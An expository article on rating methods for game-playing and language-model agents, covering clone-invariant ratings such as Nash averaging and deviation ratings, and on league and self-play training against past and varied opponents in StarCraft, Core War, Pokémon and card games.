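Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. In other games, different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, and choosing the one with maximum entropy no longer protects against clones. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −12. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves 11 times out of 12, which makes swerving and going straight equally good. Adding a second copy of "straight" changes the maximum-entropy equilibrium to one in which one driver always swerves and the other never does. For the driver who swerves, swerving is now worth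 −1 and going straight is worth −12.

Deviation ratings avoid having to choose an equilibrium. They start from a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the players' strategies and can coordinate their choices. A strategy's deviation gain is how much a player would gain on average by always using it instead of following the distribution. For player p and strategy a′, it is:

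δ_p(a′) = Σ_a σ(a) [G_p(a′, a_−p) − G_p(a)]

Here σ(a) is the probability of combination a, G_p is the payoff to player p, and a_−p is what the other players do. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no deviation gain is positive. Marris and colleagues calculate the ratings as follows:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Identify the strategies whose gains are stuck at that maximum. Record these gains as their ratings and hold them fixed.
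3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until every strategy has a rating.

Each round solves a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently, and rates at least one strategy. No rating is above zero, and higher is better.

A copy of a strategy has the same deviation gain as the original and gives the players no new outcomes, so the set of achievable gains doesn't change. The ratings don't change either, because the procedure selects gains rather than a particular distribution. It is the first clone-invariant rating method for games with any number of players and any mix of shared and conflicting interests. Adding an agent that randomly imitates existing ones also leaves the other ratings unchanged. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings match Nash averaging apart from a constant.

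Marris and colleagues applied the method to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks for language models. Two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. The third player's payoff is the difference between the two models' scores, so that player looks for tasks that separate them. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, and each was especially strong on a different task.

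The researchers also tested whether the ratings could guide development. They started with eight random strategies for each player, then repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random strategies. In a small zero-sum poker game, selecting by either plain averages or deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium in the full game. In Sheriff, a negotiation game that isn't zero-sum, only selecting by deviation ratings did. Two small games are limited evidence, but the experiment tests the ratings against something other than their own definition.

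### Optimizing for the rating

Developers try to rank higher on leaderboards, so the way a leaderboard rates agents can affect which agents they build. Liu and colleagues simulated this for language models. Each simulated model had its own level of ability in each of several unrelated skills, and each prompt drew on a mixture of them. In every round, a developer improved a model until it ranked first, then added it to the leaderboard.

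When developers optimized for Elo, the models became increasingly specialized over 32 trials. Elo reflects performance on the average prompt, so models rose fastest by improving at whichever skill the prompts tested most. Adding new prompts that separated the models well made the specialization worse, because those prompts tended to test the same skill.

Liu and colleagues' own rating uses an equilibrium between two players who choose models and one who chooses prompts. To make it clone-invariant, they replace ordinary entropy with a version that counts strategies with identical payoffs as one. In a simulation where developers optimized for this rating, the models stayed well-rounded. The equilibrium gives weight to prompts that separate the leading models, and this weight moved from one skill to another as the models improved. The simulation assumes that developers care only about rank and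 that skills are independent. If the same incentive applies in games, developers who optimize for Elo would concentrate on beating the most common kind of opponent.

The researchers then rated 17 real models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging each pair of answers eight times. At first, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. By 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first on the equilibrium ranking even with 500. When the copies were slightly inexact, the equilibrium ranking changed only gradually.

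The experiment is good evidence that the rating resists redundant prompts, but weaker evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model, because Gemini was judging its own answers and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured them.

### Active evaluation and weighting by similarity

These tests mostly start with a complete table of results, which takes a lot of work to collect. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* compares how quickly different methods find the right ranking as results arrive. At each step, a method chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. The error measure used here covers both which agents belong in the top three and their order, averaged over 10,000 steps. It ranges from zero (perfect) to one.

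In a simulation with eight agents and 50 tasks on which the agents ranked in mostly the same order, the average error was 0.009 for Elo, 0.012 for Soft Condorcet Optimization and 0.124 for Nash averaging. With data from eight agents on 57 Atari games, the best versions of these methods had errors of 0.033 for Elo, 0.019 for Soft Condorcet Optimization and 0.241 for Nash averaging. Nash averaging did badly partly because it treats tasks as opponents and gives most weight to the tasks where agents score worst. Agents can rank very differently on those tasks than they do overall.

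The Atari comparison somewhat favours Soft Condorcet Optimization. No true ranking was known, so the researchers used the one with the fewest disagreements with the individual games, which is what Soft Condorcet Optimization approximates. Nash averaging has a different aim, so a large error here means only that it estimates this overall order poorly. Still, Elo performed well, which is a reason not to dismiss it for its theoretical faults.

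Another approach is to measure redundancy directly. In *Spectral Ratings*, Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026) represent each prompt as a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. A prompt gets more weight if few others resemble it. In their example, a generalist model scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on three unrelated prompts, while a specialist scores 0, 0 and 1. The generalist has the better average, 0.57 to 0.33. Adding two more copies of the third prompt puts the specialist ahead, 0.60 to 0.38. With the new weights, the three copies together count as one prompt, so the averages return to their original values.

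In practice, the method includes a correction that keeps the weights stable when data are sparse. With this correction, exact copies can change the rating, but Kaisers and colleagues prove that the change has a limit however many copies there are. They also derive a limit for near-copies, which the invariance proofs for Nash averaging and deviation ratings don't cover.

Spectral Ratings weight prompts rather than opponents. Applying the idea to a game would require a measure of how similar two agents are, such as the difference between their win rates against everyone else. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) describes a weighting method that works with any measure of distance. The method links all items closer than some threshold, calculates weights from the resulting network, and averages the weights over a range of thresholds. The ranking would then depend on the choice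 of distance, which would still require some human judgment about the pool.

The table compares how the methods respond to exact copies.

| Method | Extra copies of an agent | Extra copies of a task or prompt | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Can change ratings | Can change ratings | Any scores |
| Elo | Can change ratings | Can change ratings | Two-player, zero-sum games |
| Nash averaging | No effect | No effect | Two-player, zero-sum games |
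| Alpha-Rank | Can change ratings | Can change ratings | Games with any number of players |
| Maximal lotteries | No effect | Can change ratings | Ballots |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | Can change ratings, but a Condorcet winner stays first | Can change ratings | Ballots, including incomplete ones |
| Deviation ratings | No effect | No effect | Games with any number of players |
| Equilibrium ratings of Liu and colleagues | No effect | No effect | Games with any number of players |
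| Spectral Ratings | No effect | Limited effect | Scores on prompts |

### Objections and replies

Equilibrium ratings can be sensitive to noise. Suppose each pair among R, P, S and M plays 100 games. M's true win rate against each of the others is 55%, but it has about a one in three chance of winning fewer than half its games against at least one of them. If M wins only 48 games against R and every other result is as expected, the equilibrium puts 83% of its weight on M, 12% on R and 5% on P. M, R and P now tie at 50%, and S drops from 45% to 43%, even though its own results haven't changed.

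Larger jumps are possible. In an example adapted from Balduzzi and colleagues, D beats E 82% of the time, E beats F 82% of the time, and D and F are almost even. If F has a tiny advantage over D, the three agents form a cycle and all score 50%. If D has the tiny advantage, it gets all the weight in the equilibrium and E's score drops to 18%. Balduzzi and colleagues reply that an equilibrium calculated from a slightly inaccurate table is still almost unbeatable in the accurate one. This is true of the equilibrium mixture, but the scores that a leaderboard would print can still jump. They also mention a smoother alternative, which isn't clone-invariant.

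Ties are another common complaint. Marris and colleagues argue that when several models are best at different things, ranking one above another requires a further assumption about which of those things matter. This is a reasonable defence of the four-way tie on LiveBench. It is weaker for R, P and S when M is in the table, because they would tie even if one of them beat the other two every time, as long as each still won 45% of the time against M.

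The tie occurs because the weight falls on very few opponents. The strongest opponents are the ones that matter to someone choosing an agent to enter against M, but weighting so few opponents bases the scores on a small part of the data. With 100 games per pair, R, P and S have each played 300 games, of which only 100 count.

Most of these ratings also can't predict the result of a particular game. R and P have the same Nash average, but P beats R 80% of the time. Elo does give a prediction for every pair, though an unreliable one when there are cycles. A leaderboard could rank agents by an equilibrium rating and predict games from the win-rate table or multidimensional Elo.

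Clone invariance is not always desirable. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to prefer different weights. If 60% of the customers facing the poker bot from the first section play in nearly the same way, that style should count for 60% of the bot's score, because the bot will have to play all of those customers even though they are technically clones.

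## Training against latest, past and varied opponents

Rating methods can change how much each opponent counts, but they don't change the agents. Training does, so the choice of opponents matters there too. An agent that has practised only against its latest version may have different weaknesses from one that has also practised against all its earlier versions, even if both have the same leaderboard rating. The most detailed experiments on this come from work on AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft agent.

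### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They see only what their own units can see. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. An agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, so it is very unlikely to find a good strategy by choosing actions at random.

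Vinyals and colleagues therefore began with imitation. They trained a network for each race, using a total of 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the human rankings, and every agent started as a copy of one of these networks. They then trained twelve agents at once by reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays games and adjusts its network to win more often. From time to time they added a frozen copy of each agent to the league, the growing pool from which the agents drew their opponents. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

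| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players; 15% saved main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Main agents, current or saved | All saved players |
| When it saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
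| Return to the imitation network | Never | After every saved copy | With 25% probability after a saved copy |

The main agents are the ones that later played humans. A main exploiter only has to beat them. If it finds, for example, an early attack that they can't stop, its saved copy stays in the league, and the main agents keep facing that attack until they learn to defend against it. The exploiter then restarts from the imitation network, which makes it more likely to find a different attack.

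League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. No main exploiter trains against them, so they can be specialists with obvious weaknesses. After 44 days of training, the league had almost 900 players.

### Choosing among saved players

Fictitious self-play, the neural-network version of fictitious play, picks evenly among all saved players. Vinyals and colleagues found that this wastes many games on players that the learner beats almost every time. Their alternative, prioritized fictitious self-play, has learner A meet saved player B with probability:

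f(P(A beats B)) / Σ_C f(P(A beats C))

The sum covers every candidate opponent C, and f is a weighting function. The default is the rule from the first section, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents. Struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, because they would learn little from losing every game. This function is largest at a 50% win rate, so it favours opponents at the learner's own level. Main exploiters also use it against older copies of the main agents, for example when they win less than 20% of games against the current copies.

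For a league of four saved players, the three ways of choosing give these shares of games, with p set to 2:

| Learner's win rate against the player | Even choice | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 25% | 73% | 16% |

The default rule matters most when a rare strategy reliably beats the learner. Suppose a learner beats 899 of 900 saved players 95% of the time and always loses to the last one. If opponents are chosen evenly, it meets that player in one game out of 900, and it can average a win rate of about 95% without ever learning to beat that player. Under the default rule with p = 2, it meets that player in 31% of its games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximizing an agent's worst result in the league, whereas choosing evenly maximizes its average result.

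### Self-play against past versions

Vinyals and colleagues trained reduced versions of the system to see how much each part contributed. These experiments used one map, only Protoss-versus-Protoss games, and at most 10 billion training steps. The league contained only main agents, except in experiments about exploiters. The table compares four ways of choosing opponents.

| Training opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
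|---|---|---|
| Past versions, chosen evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The Elo ratings come from games against a fixed set of test agents. The last column shows the agent's worst result against any of its earlier versions, averaged over training.

Self-play and the half-and-half mixture have almost the same test Elo. The gap is 21 points, which predicts that the mixture would win 51% of games between the two under the paper's Elo formula, which uses e where the usual one uses 10. But self-play did far worse on retention. Its lowest win rate against earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture, so at a typical point in training self-play lost to some earlier version more often than not. A leaderboard that rated only the two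 final agents against these test agents would have shown almost none of this difference.

The agents that trained only on past versions kept their old skills about as well as those trained on the mixture, but their ratings were hundreds of points lower. An agent can therefore do well against its own past versions and still be weak, because those versions may have been weak too. Vinyals and colleagues credit self-play with faster learning, and the ratings fit that explanation. But training was limited to 10 billion steps, so the ratings don't show whether fictitious self-play would eventually have caught up.

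### Adding exploiters

In the same reduced setup, adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agent's test Elo from 1,540 to 1,693. Adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Both gains are much larger than the mixture's 21-point lead over self-play.

The test agents may have favoured the larger leagues, though. Of the 57 test agents, 17 played particular human strategies and 40 were early players from the full league, half of them league exploiters. A main agent that trained against league exploiters had therefore met opponents produced in the same way as about a third of the test agents. Training the exploiters also took hardware. They made up nine of the twelve agents in the full league, and each used as much hardware as a main agent. A main agent given all of the exploiters' hardware might have improved considerably without them.

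Vinyals and colleagues also used a measure of the whole league, called relative population performance. It puts league A's players in the rows of a table and league B's in the columns, with the row player's win rate in each cell. Each league then chooses a mixture of its own players, and the measure is league A's win rate when both mixtures are in equilibrium:

Σ_i Σ_j p_i W_ij q_j

Here W_ij is the win rate of A's player i against B's player j, and p and q are the equilibrium mixtures.

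Among the agents R, P and S from the earlier sections, R beats S, S beats P and P beats R, each 80% of the time. If league A contains R and P, and league B contains only S, A's best strategy is always to play R. Its relative population performance is therefore 80%, although the average win rate of its two players is only 50%. If league B adds a copy of P, which usually beats R, A's equilibrium mixture becomes one third R and two thirds P, and its performance falls to 40%. As with Nash averaging, adding a second copy of S or P to league B would not change the result.

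The league of main agents scored 6% on this measure, the league with main exploiters 35%, and the league with both kinds of exploiter 62%. This is good evidence that exploiters make a league's set of players harder for other leagues to exploit. It is weaker evidence about the main agent, because the league can use its best mixture of players and the main agent plays alone.

### Tests on the full league

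For the full 44-day run, Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against the 17 agents that follow human strategies, which were not part of the league. They had trained these opponents without exploiters and assigned each a hand-picked strategy, such as attacking early with flying units. The share of these opponents that the main agents beat rose steadily during training. A main agent counted as beating an opponent if it won more than 80 of 160 games, so winning 81 games counted the same as winning all 160.

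The researchers also calculated a Nash equilibrium over all the players that existed at each point in training. Most of the weight went to recent players, whereas old players would have kept re-entering the equilibrium if the league had been cycling through the same strategies. Player 40, for example, entered the equilibrium when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players dominated it. Like any Nash average, this result covers only the players included in the calculation, so it is evidence that the league retained its skill against past opponents, but not evidence of worst-case robustness.

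Among cycles in the league in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time, about 3,000,000 included an exploiter and about 200 consisted only of main agents. The larger number of exploiters can't explain this difference. If a quarter of the players were main agents, about one group of three in 64 would contain only main agents, yet only one cycle in 15,000 did. An Elo rating would therefore describe a pool of AlphaStar's main agents fairly well but a pool with exploiters badly, although both come from the same training run.

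The main exploiters performed worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but it could also mean that the exploiters were becoming worse at finding weaknesses. Later work on StarCraft suggests that this happened at least in part.

### Smaller StarCraft leagues

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent (2020) tried to repeat the method with much less computation. Their league for the Zerg race had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, and it generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. The main agent improved, but in several attempts it settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the exploiters produced few kinds of unit. The league had all of AlphaStar's roles, but its members played alike, so assigning different roles doesn't by itself produce varied opponents. The researchers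 suspected that the agents hadn't explored enough.

Han and colleagues addressed this by giving new exploiters varied starting points. They divided the human games by unit type or strategy and trained a separate imitation network on each part. New "specific exploiters" started from these networks, so one might begin as an expert in a certain flying unit. Other new exploiters resumed the training of old ones. After 57 days, the final agents won 35 of 36 games against four strong human players, two of them at Grandmaster level, the highest human league. Han and colleagues had also changed the learning method and taught the main agent some basic rules of the game, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of varied opponents.

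A later Tencent system, ROA-Star, addressed a problem with AlphaStar's exploiters. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reimplemented AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent or the league. Each new exploiter starts from the imitation network but faces a stronger main agent than the last one did, so an unrestricted search of all possible strategies may no longer find a weakness in the time available.

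ROA-Star kept AlphaStar's exploiters and added two kinds that follow an assigned strategy. "Exploitative" exploiters start from the latest main agent and refine a strategy that agent already wins with often. "Explorative" exploiters start from the imitation network and pursue a strategy that the main agent carries out poorly, and so has probably explored little. Each new exploiter keeps its strategy until its next reset, so its training concentrates on one possible weakness. Huang and colleagues report that these exploiters found more weaknesses and that the resulting main agent was significantly stronger than their version of AlphaStar. Not all of that strength came from the new exploiters, because the researchers also trained their agents to predict the opponent's hidden units and rewarded them for scouting.

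ROA-Star won 35 of 65 games against four professional players. Three of the four played 20 games each, which gave them time to look for weaknesses.

Huang and colleagues also noticed that, in the replays DeepMind released, Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun towers next to the opponent's base early in the game. Vinyals and colleagues give the cannon rush as an example of the strategies their held-out agents followed, so a steadily rising score against those agents didn't guarantee that AlphaStar could handle the same strategies from human players.

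### Programs that evolve against their predecessors

StarCraft leagues take so much computing power that researchers rarely repeat a run. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used Core War, a game that needs less, and could run each experiment 96 times. In Core War, two or more short programs share the memory of a simulated computer. Each tries to keep running while crashing the others, for example by overwriting their instructions.

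GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, wrote the programs and suggested changes to them. Each run began with a different human-written program. In every round, the system produced many variants, kept the best of each behavioural type, and chose as champion the one that did best in a battle against earlier champions. The setting K determined how many earlier champions took part, so each new program faced only the latest champion with K = 1 and the last ten with K = 10.

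Kumar and colleagues first tested training against a single fixed opponent, evolving a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. Of the human programs, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved program. But most of the evolved programs were specialists, and on average each won or drew against only 27.9% of the human programs.

The champions from the multi-round runs then fought one-on-one battles against 317 human-written programs that they hadn't met in training. The share of these programs that a champion beat or drew with rose over the rounds for every value of K. Lengthening the history from K = 1 to K = 10 reduced the number of rock–paper–scissors cycles among the champions by 77%.

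Generalization therefore improved even when programs faced only the latest champion (K = 1), which seems to count against the need for past opponents. But the researchers also seeded the search with all previous champions at the start of each round, so even with K = 1 the system could go back to an old design and improve it. The experiment tests the effect of facing past opponents fairly well, but not what happens when a system keeps no past champions at all.

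Across the 96 runs, the champions' results against each human opponent also became more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. Two leaderboard entries with quite different code could therefore get nearly the same results against each opponent, and ratings are based on those results.

### Varied teams in Pokémon

*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared self-play with methods that use past opponents in competitive Pokémon, where each side brings a team of six creatures and fights with two at a time. There are roughly 10^139 possible teams, and the best way to play depends on both sides' teams. The researchers trained agents on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams.

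The study compared self-play, fictitious play and double oracle. Double oracle keeps a table of results between all saved versions, finds a Nash equilibrium of that table, and draws the learner's opponents from the equilibrium mixture. It then adds the learner's next saved version to the table. Each method trained one agent from scratch and another from a network that imitated human games, with the same number of training steps. The study then used Alpha-Rank to rank these six agents along with five others, including simple rule-based players and a language model.

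| Training method | 1 team | 4 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then self-play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Imitation, then fictitious play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Imitation, then double oracle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-play from scratch | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Fictitious play from scratch | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Double oracle from scratch | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The agents that began by imitating humans took the top three places every time. Angliss and colleagues consider the differences among those three negligible with 4, 16 or 64 teams. In this game, starting with imitation mattered far more than whether the agent then trained against its current or past versions.

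The number of teams used in training made a larger difference than the choice among past selves. When both sides used a team that every agent had trained with, the best agent from the one-team setting beat the best agent from the 64-team setting in 70% of games. When both used teams that neither had seen, the one-team agent won only 33%. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on the teams a leaderboard uses.

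None of this made the agents hard to exploit. The researchers trained exploiters against the top agent from each setting, and almost all the exploiters ended up winning nearly every game. The one-team agent did better than the others, but only against an exploiter trained from scratch. It probably had an advantage because all the exploiters used the single team it had specialized in.

### When self-play does as well

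*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that agents need past opponents. Researchers had long assumed that cycles make plain self-play fail in games with hidden information. Many therefore built on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimization, which adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that no one had tested plain self-play fairly.

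Earlier studies had mostly reported exploitability in tiny games, or head-to-head results in large ones, where cycles make it unclear which agent is better. To get a reliable measure for a fair trial, Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five larger games. These are Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, and four versions of noughts and crosses and 3 × 3 Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart.

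The researchers tested seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods, which play against themselves and make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. The other four included one based on each established approach. Each algorithm was run three times with each of 50 combinations of settings in each game, or 5,250 runs in total. They then reran the five best combinations for each algorithm in each game ten times with new random seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

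The generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal to one another. Fictitious play matched or nearly matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. Double oracle did poorly in most games, and the method based on counterfactual regret minimization was never competitive. Head-to-head results were similar. In noughts and crosses with hidden moves, for example, the policy gradient method PPO averaged 0.28 per game against fictitious play and 0.37 against double oracle, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1.

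The generic methods avoid endless cycling because they don't simply chase the best response. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next policy π to maximize:

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

The first term is the expected value of the agent's actions. KL measures how much two policies differ. The second term penalizes policies far from a reference policy ρ, which could be choosing at random, and the third penalizes large changes from the current policy π_t. The constants α and η set the strength of the penalties. In rock–paper–scissors, the penalties keep each new version from switching completely to the move that beats the previous version, and pull it towards an even mixture of moves. With suitable constants, the swings between moves shrink.

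PPO has an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and works in much the same way as the second term. A bonus of 0.05 to 0.2 gave the best average results, but common software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Self-play may have done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers tested it with settings designed for problems without an opponent.

By contrast, settings alone don't explain fictitious play's weakness. Rudolph and colleagues also ran it with exact best responses instead of neural networks. After 512 iterations, its exploitability was still 0.29 in one version of noughts and crosses, while a form of counterfactual regret minimization had reached 0.0004. Fictitious play eventually approaches an equilibrium, but this can take far longer than a training budget allows.

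### Reconciling the results

Rudolph and colleagues' results partly agree with AlphaStar's. In AlphaStar's reduced experiments, training only on past versions also gave the lowest test Elo, and self-play alone came close to the best. The best methods there combined self-play with past opponents and exploiters, and Rudolph and colleagues did not test any such combination. They also tested only one version each of fictitious play and double oracle, although dozens exist. Their results are strong evidence against assuming that past opponents always help, but they provide little evidence about leagues.

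The size of the game probably matters too. In a small board game, some added randomness is enough for an agent to find most useful strategies. In StarCraft, an agent that has learned to fight on the ground would need thousands of well-chosen steps to discover that an air force works better, and its first clumsy attempts would lose. Training on human games and against varied opponents can lead it to such strategies.

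AlphaStar's experiments with human data support this explanation. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network reached a test Elo of 1,020. A penalty for moving too far from human play raised this to 1,400, and rewards for following particular human strategies raised it to 1,540. Both gains are much larger than the 21-point difference between self-play and the mixture with past opponents. The penalty resembles the second term in magnetic mirror descent, with human play as the reference policy. AlphaStar's self-play therefore already had a similar penalty and still lost to its own past versions, so a penalty that works in small games may not be enough in StarCraft.

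Training length also differed. Rudolph and colleagues stopped at 10 million steps, a thousandth of the limit in AlphaStar's reduced experiments. Rudolph and colleagues' early trials suggested that all the algorithms were still improving at that point, so a method that learns slowly might look better after a longer run.

Finally, the studies measured different things. AlphaStar's self-play did well on test Elo but poorly on retention. Rudolph and colleagues measured worst-case robustness, which also limits how much an agent can lose to its past versions, so an agent with low enough exploitability doesn't need to practise against them. Ranking first among rival agents doesn't guarantee this robustness. In the Pokémon study, self-play after imitation ranked first in three of the four settings, as the policy gradient hypothesis would suggest, but exploiters still learned to beat it in almost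 every game.

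## Scoring the same agents against different opponents

Training experiments change both the agents and their opponents, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a difference in rating. Scoring the same fixed agents against several opponent pools better isolates the effect of the opponents. If the agents' ranking changes between pools, a rating from one pool is a poor guide to results in another.

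### Trained agents against outsiders

Karthik Ragunath Ananda Kumar ran such a test for *Alpha-Kitten*, using a two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens. Each player starts with eight cards, and the 35-card draw pile contains one Exploding Kitten. A player who draws it loses unless they hold a Defuse card. Other cards let a player skip a draw, look at upcoming cards, cancel the opponent's move or force the opponent to take extra turns. Neither player sees the other's hand, and luck decides many games.

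The leagues in which the agents trained had no exploiters. Each league held some fixed opponents and copies of the learner, saved every 10,000 games. Over a run of 1.25 million games, the copies grew to make up most of the pool. Ananda Kumar tried five recipes, which differ in the teachers an agent imitated before joining the league and in the opponents it met there. Each recipe had two runs with different learning methods, making ten runs in all. Recipe A-plus differs from recipe A only in reserving at least 40% of the learner's games for fixed opponents.

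The evaluation took 1,326,300 games. Each recipe's saved agents first played each other, and the best ten from each recipe went on to a 50-agent round robin with 500 games per pair. The top 20 then met in a playoff with 2,000 games per pair. They also played four outside opponents: a player that moves at random, a rule-based bot, and the language models Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The table shows the average results for each recipe's playoff agents.

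| Recipe | Teachers copied before league play | Agents in playoff | Wins against language models | Wins against random player | Wins against rule-based bot | Average place in playoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | Five algorithms and the rule-based bot | 3 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A | Same as A-plus | 5 | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | Six versions of one algorithm (GRPO) | 9 | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
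| B-ppo | Six versions of another (PPO) | 1 | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| D | None | 2 | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |

A-plus did best against all four outsiders, but its three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Recipe A is the most informative comparison because it differs from A-plus in only one setting. Changing that setting cut the share of games lost to the language models from 14.8% to 7.3%, but the average playoff place got worse.

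Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays copies of itself learns to beat opponents that play as it does, which are the ones it meets in the playoff. By the end of training, A-plus agents still played 58–60% of their games against fixed opponents, compared with about 30% for the B recipes and 3% for D. The explanation fits the results, but Ananda Kumar didn't test it by trying several values of the setting and has no record of how often recipe A agents played fixed opponents.

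Scores against the random player and the rule-based bot are weaker evidence than scores against the language models, because both were among the fixed opponents in training. A-plus agents had practised against them more than the other agents had, so they could be expected to score well. Only the language models were new to every agent. Even against them, the trade-off between beating outsiders and beating fellow agents was not strict, since the playoff winner, from B-grpo, won 92.2% of its games against the language models, statistically tied with the A-plus agents.

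Nine of the playoff pool's 20 agents are saved versions from a single B-grpo run, so an agent that struggles against that run's style of play can lose nine matches because of one weakness. The saved versions affect scores in much the same way as exact clones would.

Across the 20 agents, rank in the playoff did not predict rank against the language models. The Spearman correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones, −1 for reversed ones) was −0.12 when the playoff ranking counted matches won and −0.28 when it used Bradley–Terry ratings. With only 20 agents, values this small can easily arise by chance, so they are not evidence that a high rating makes an agent worse against outsiders. All 20 agents had qualified by rating, and each won at least 77% of its games against each language model. A rating may separate strong agents from weak ones without predicting which of the strong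 ones will do best against a new opponent.

### Counting games and counting matches

The agents' order also depended on how Ananda Kumar counted wins. One method counts individual games, as a Bradley–Terry rating does. The other groups all the games between two agents into a match, which goes to the agent that wins more than half of them. Counting games rewards winning by a large margin, while counting matches rewards beating many opponents.

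In the 50-agent round robin, the final agent from recipe A won the most games (58.5%), but it lost 11 of its 49 matches and ranked eighth by matches won. The agent that later won the playoff took 57.0% of its games and lost two matches. The recipe A agent's win rates ranged from 37% against its hardest opponent to 76% against its easiest, while the playoff winner's ranged from 49% to 70%.

The playoff removed the 30 lower-rated agents, and the two leaders changed places. The B-grpo agent won 54.5% of its playoff games and all 19 matches. The recipe A agent won 53.9% of its games and still ranked second by rating, although it lost 11 of 19 matches. The order changed in the same way in the earlier three-player example when the weakest player left the pool.

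Cycles were common too. In the 50-agent tournament, 15% of the trios drawn from the top 20 beat each other in a circle, compared with 0% for a perfect order and an average of 25% if coin tosses decided every match. Some of these cycles are probably noise, since 500 games can't reliably separate two nearly equal agents. But noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement with the ratings, because the lower-rated agent won by a statistically clear margin in 26 of the 190 pairs among the top 20. Chance would produce about five such results if every pair were exactly even.

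Every recipe used a single random seed, so a difference between two recipes could be due to chance. The learners always moved first in training but alternated between moving first and second in evaluation. The first player won 63.4% of games in the 50-agent tournament, so each agent played half its test games from a weaker position it had never practised. This handicap applied to every recipe but may have changed the gaps between them. The findings about cycles and counting methods don't depend on the seed in the same way, because they describe the agents that played. Ananda Kumar recommends publishing a rating, a match record and results against outside opponents, and stating which of them supports any claim about the best agent.

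### Average return and worst loss

Lanctot and colleagues compare two ways of scoring agents against the same pool of opponents in their repeated rock–paper–scissors benchmark. A match lasts 1,000 throws, and each player can use the history to predict the other's next throw. A won throw scores 1 and a lost throw −1, so the maximum score is 1,000. The pool contains 43 bots from competitions that Darse Billings ran around 2000. Programmers entered 25 of them, and the other 18 are seed bots, many of them simple. For example, Rockbot always throws rock, and Copybot throws whatever beats its opponent's previous throw.

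The population return is a bot's average score against an opponent drawn evenly from the pool. The within-population exploitability is its average loss to the pool member that beats it most heavily:

WithinPopExpl(i) = max over bots j of (average score of j against i)

Both measures come from the same table of results, but the return weights every opponent equally, while the exploitability puts all the weight on one opponent.

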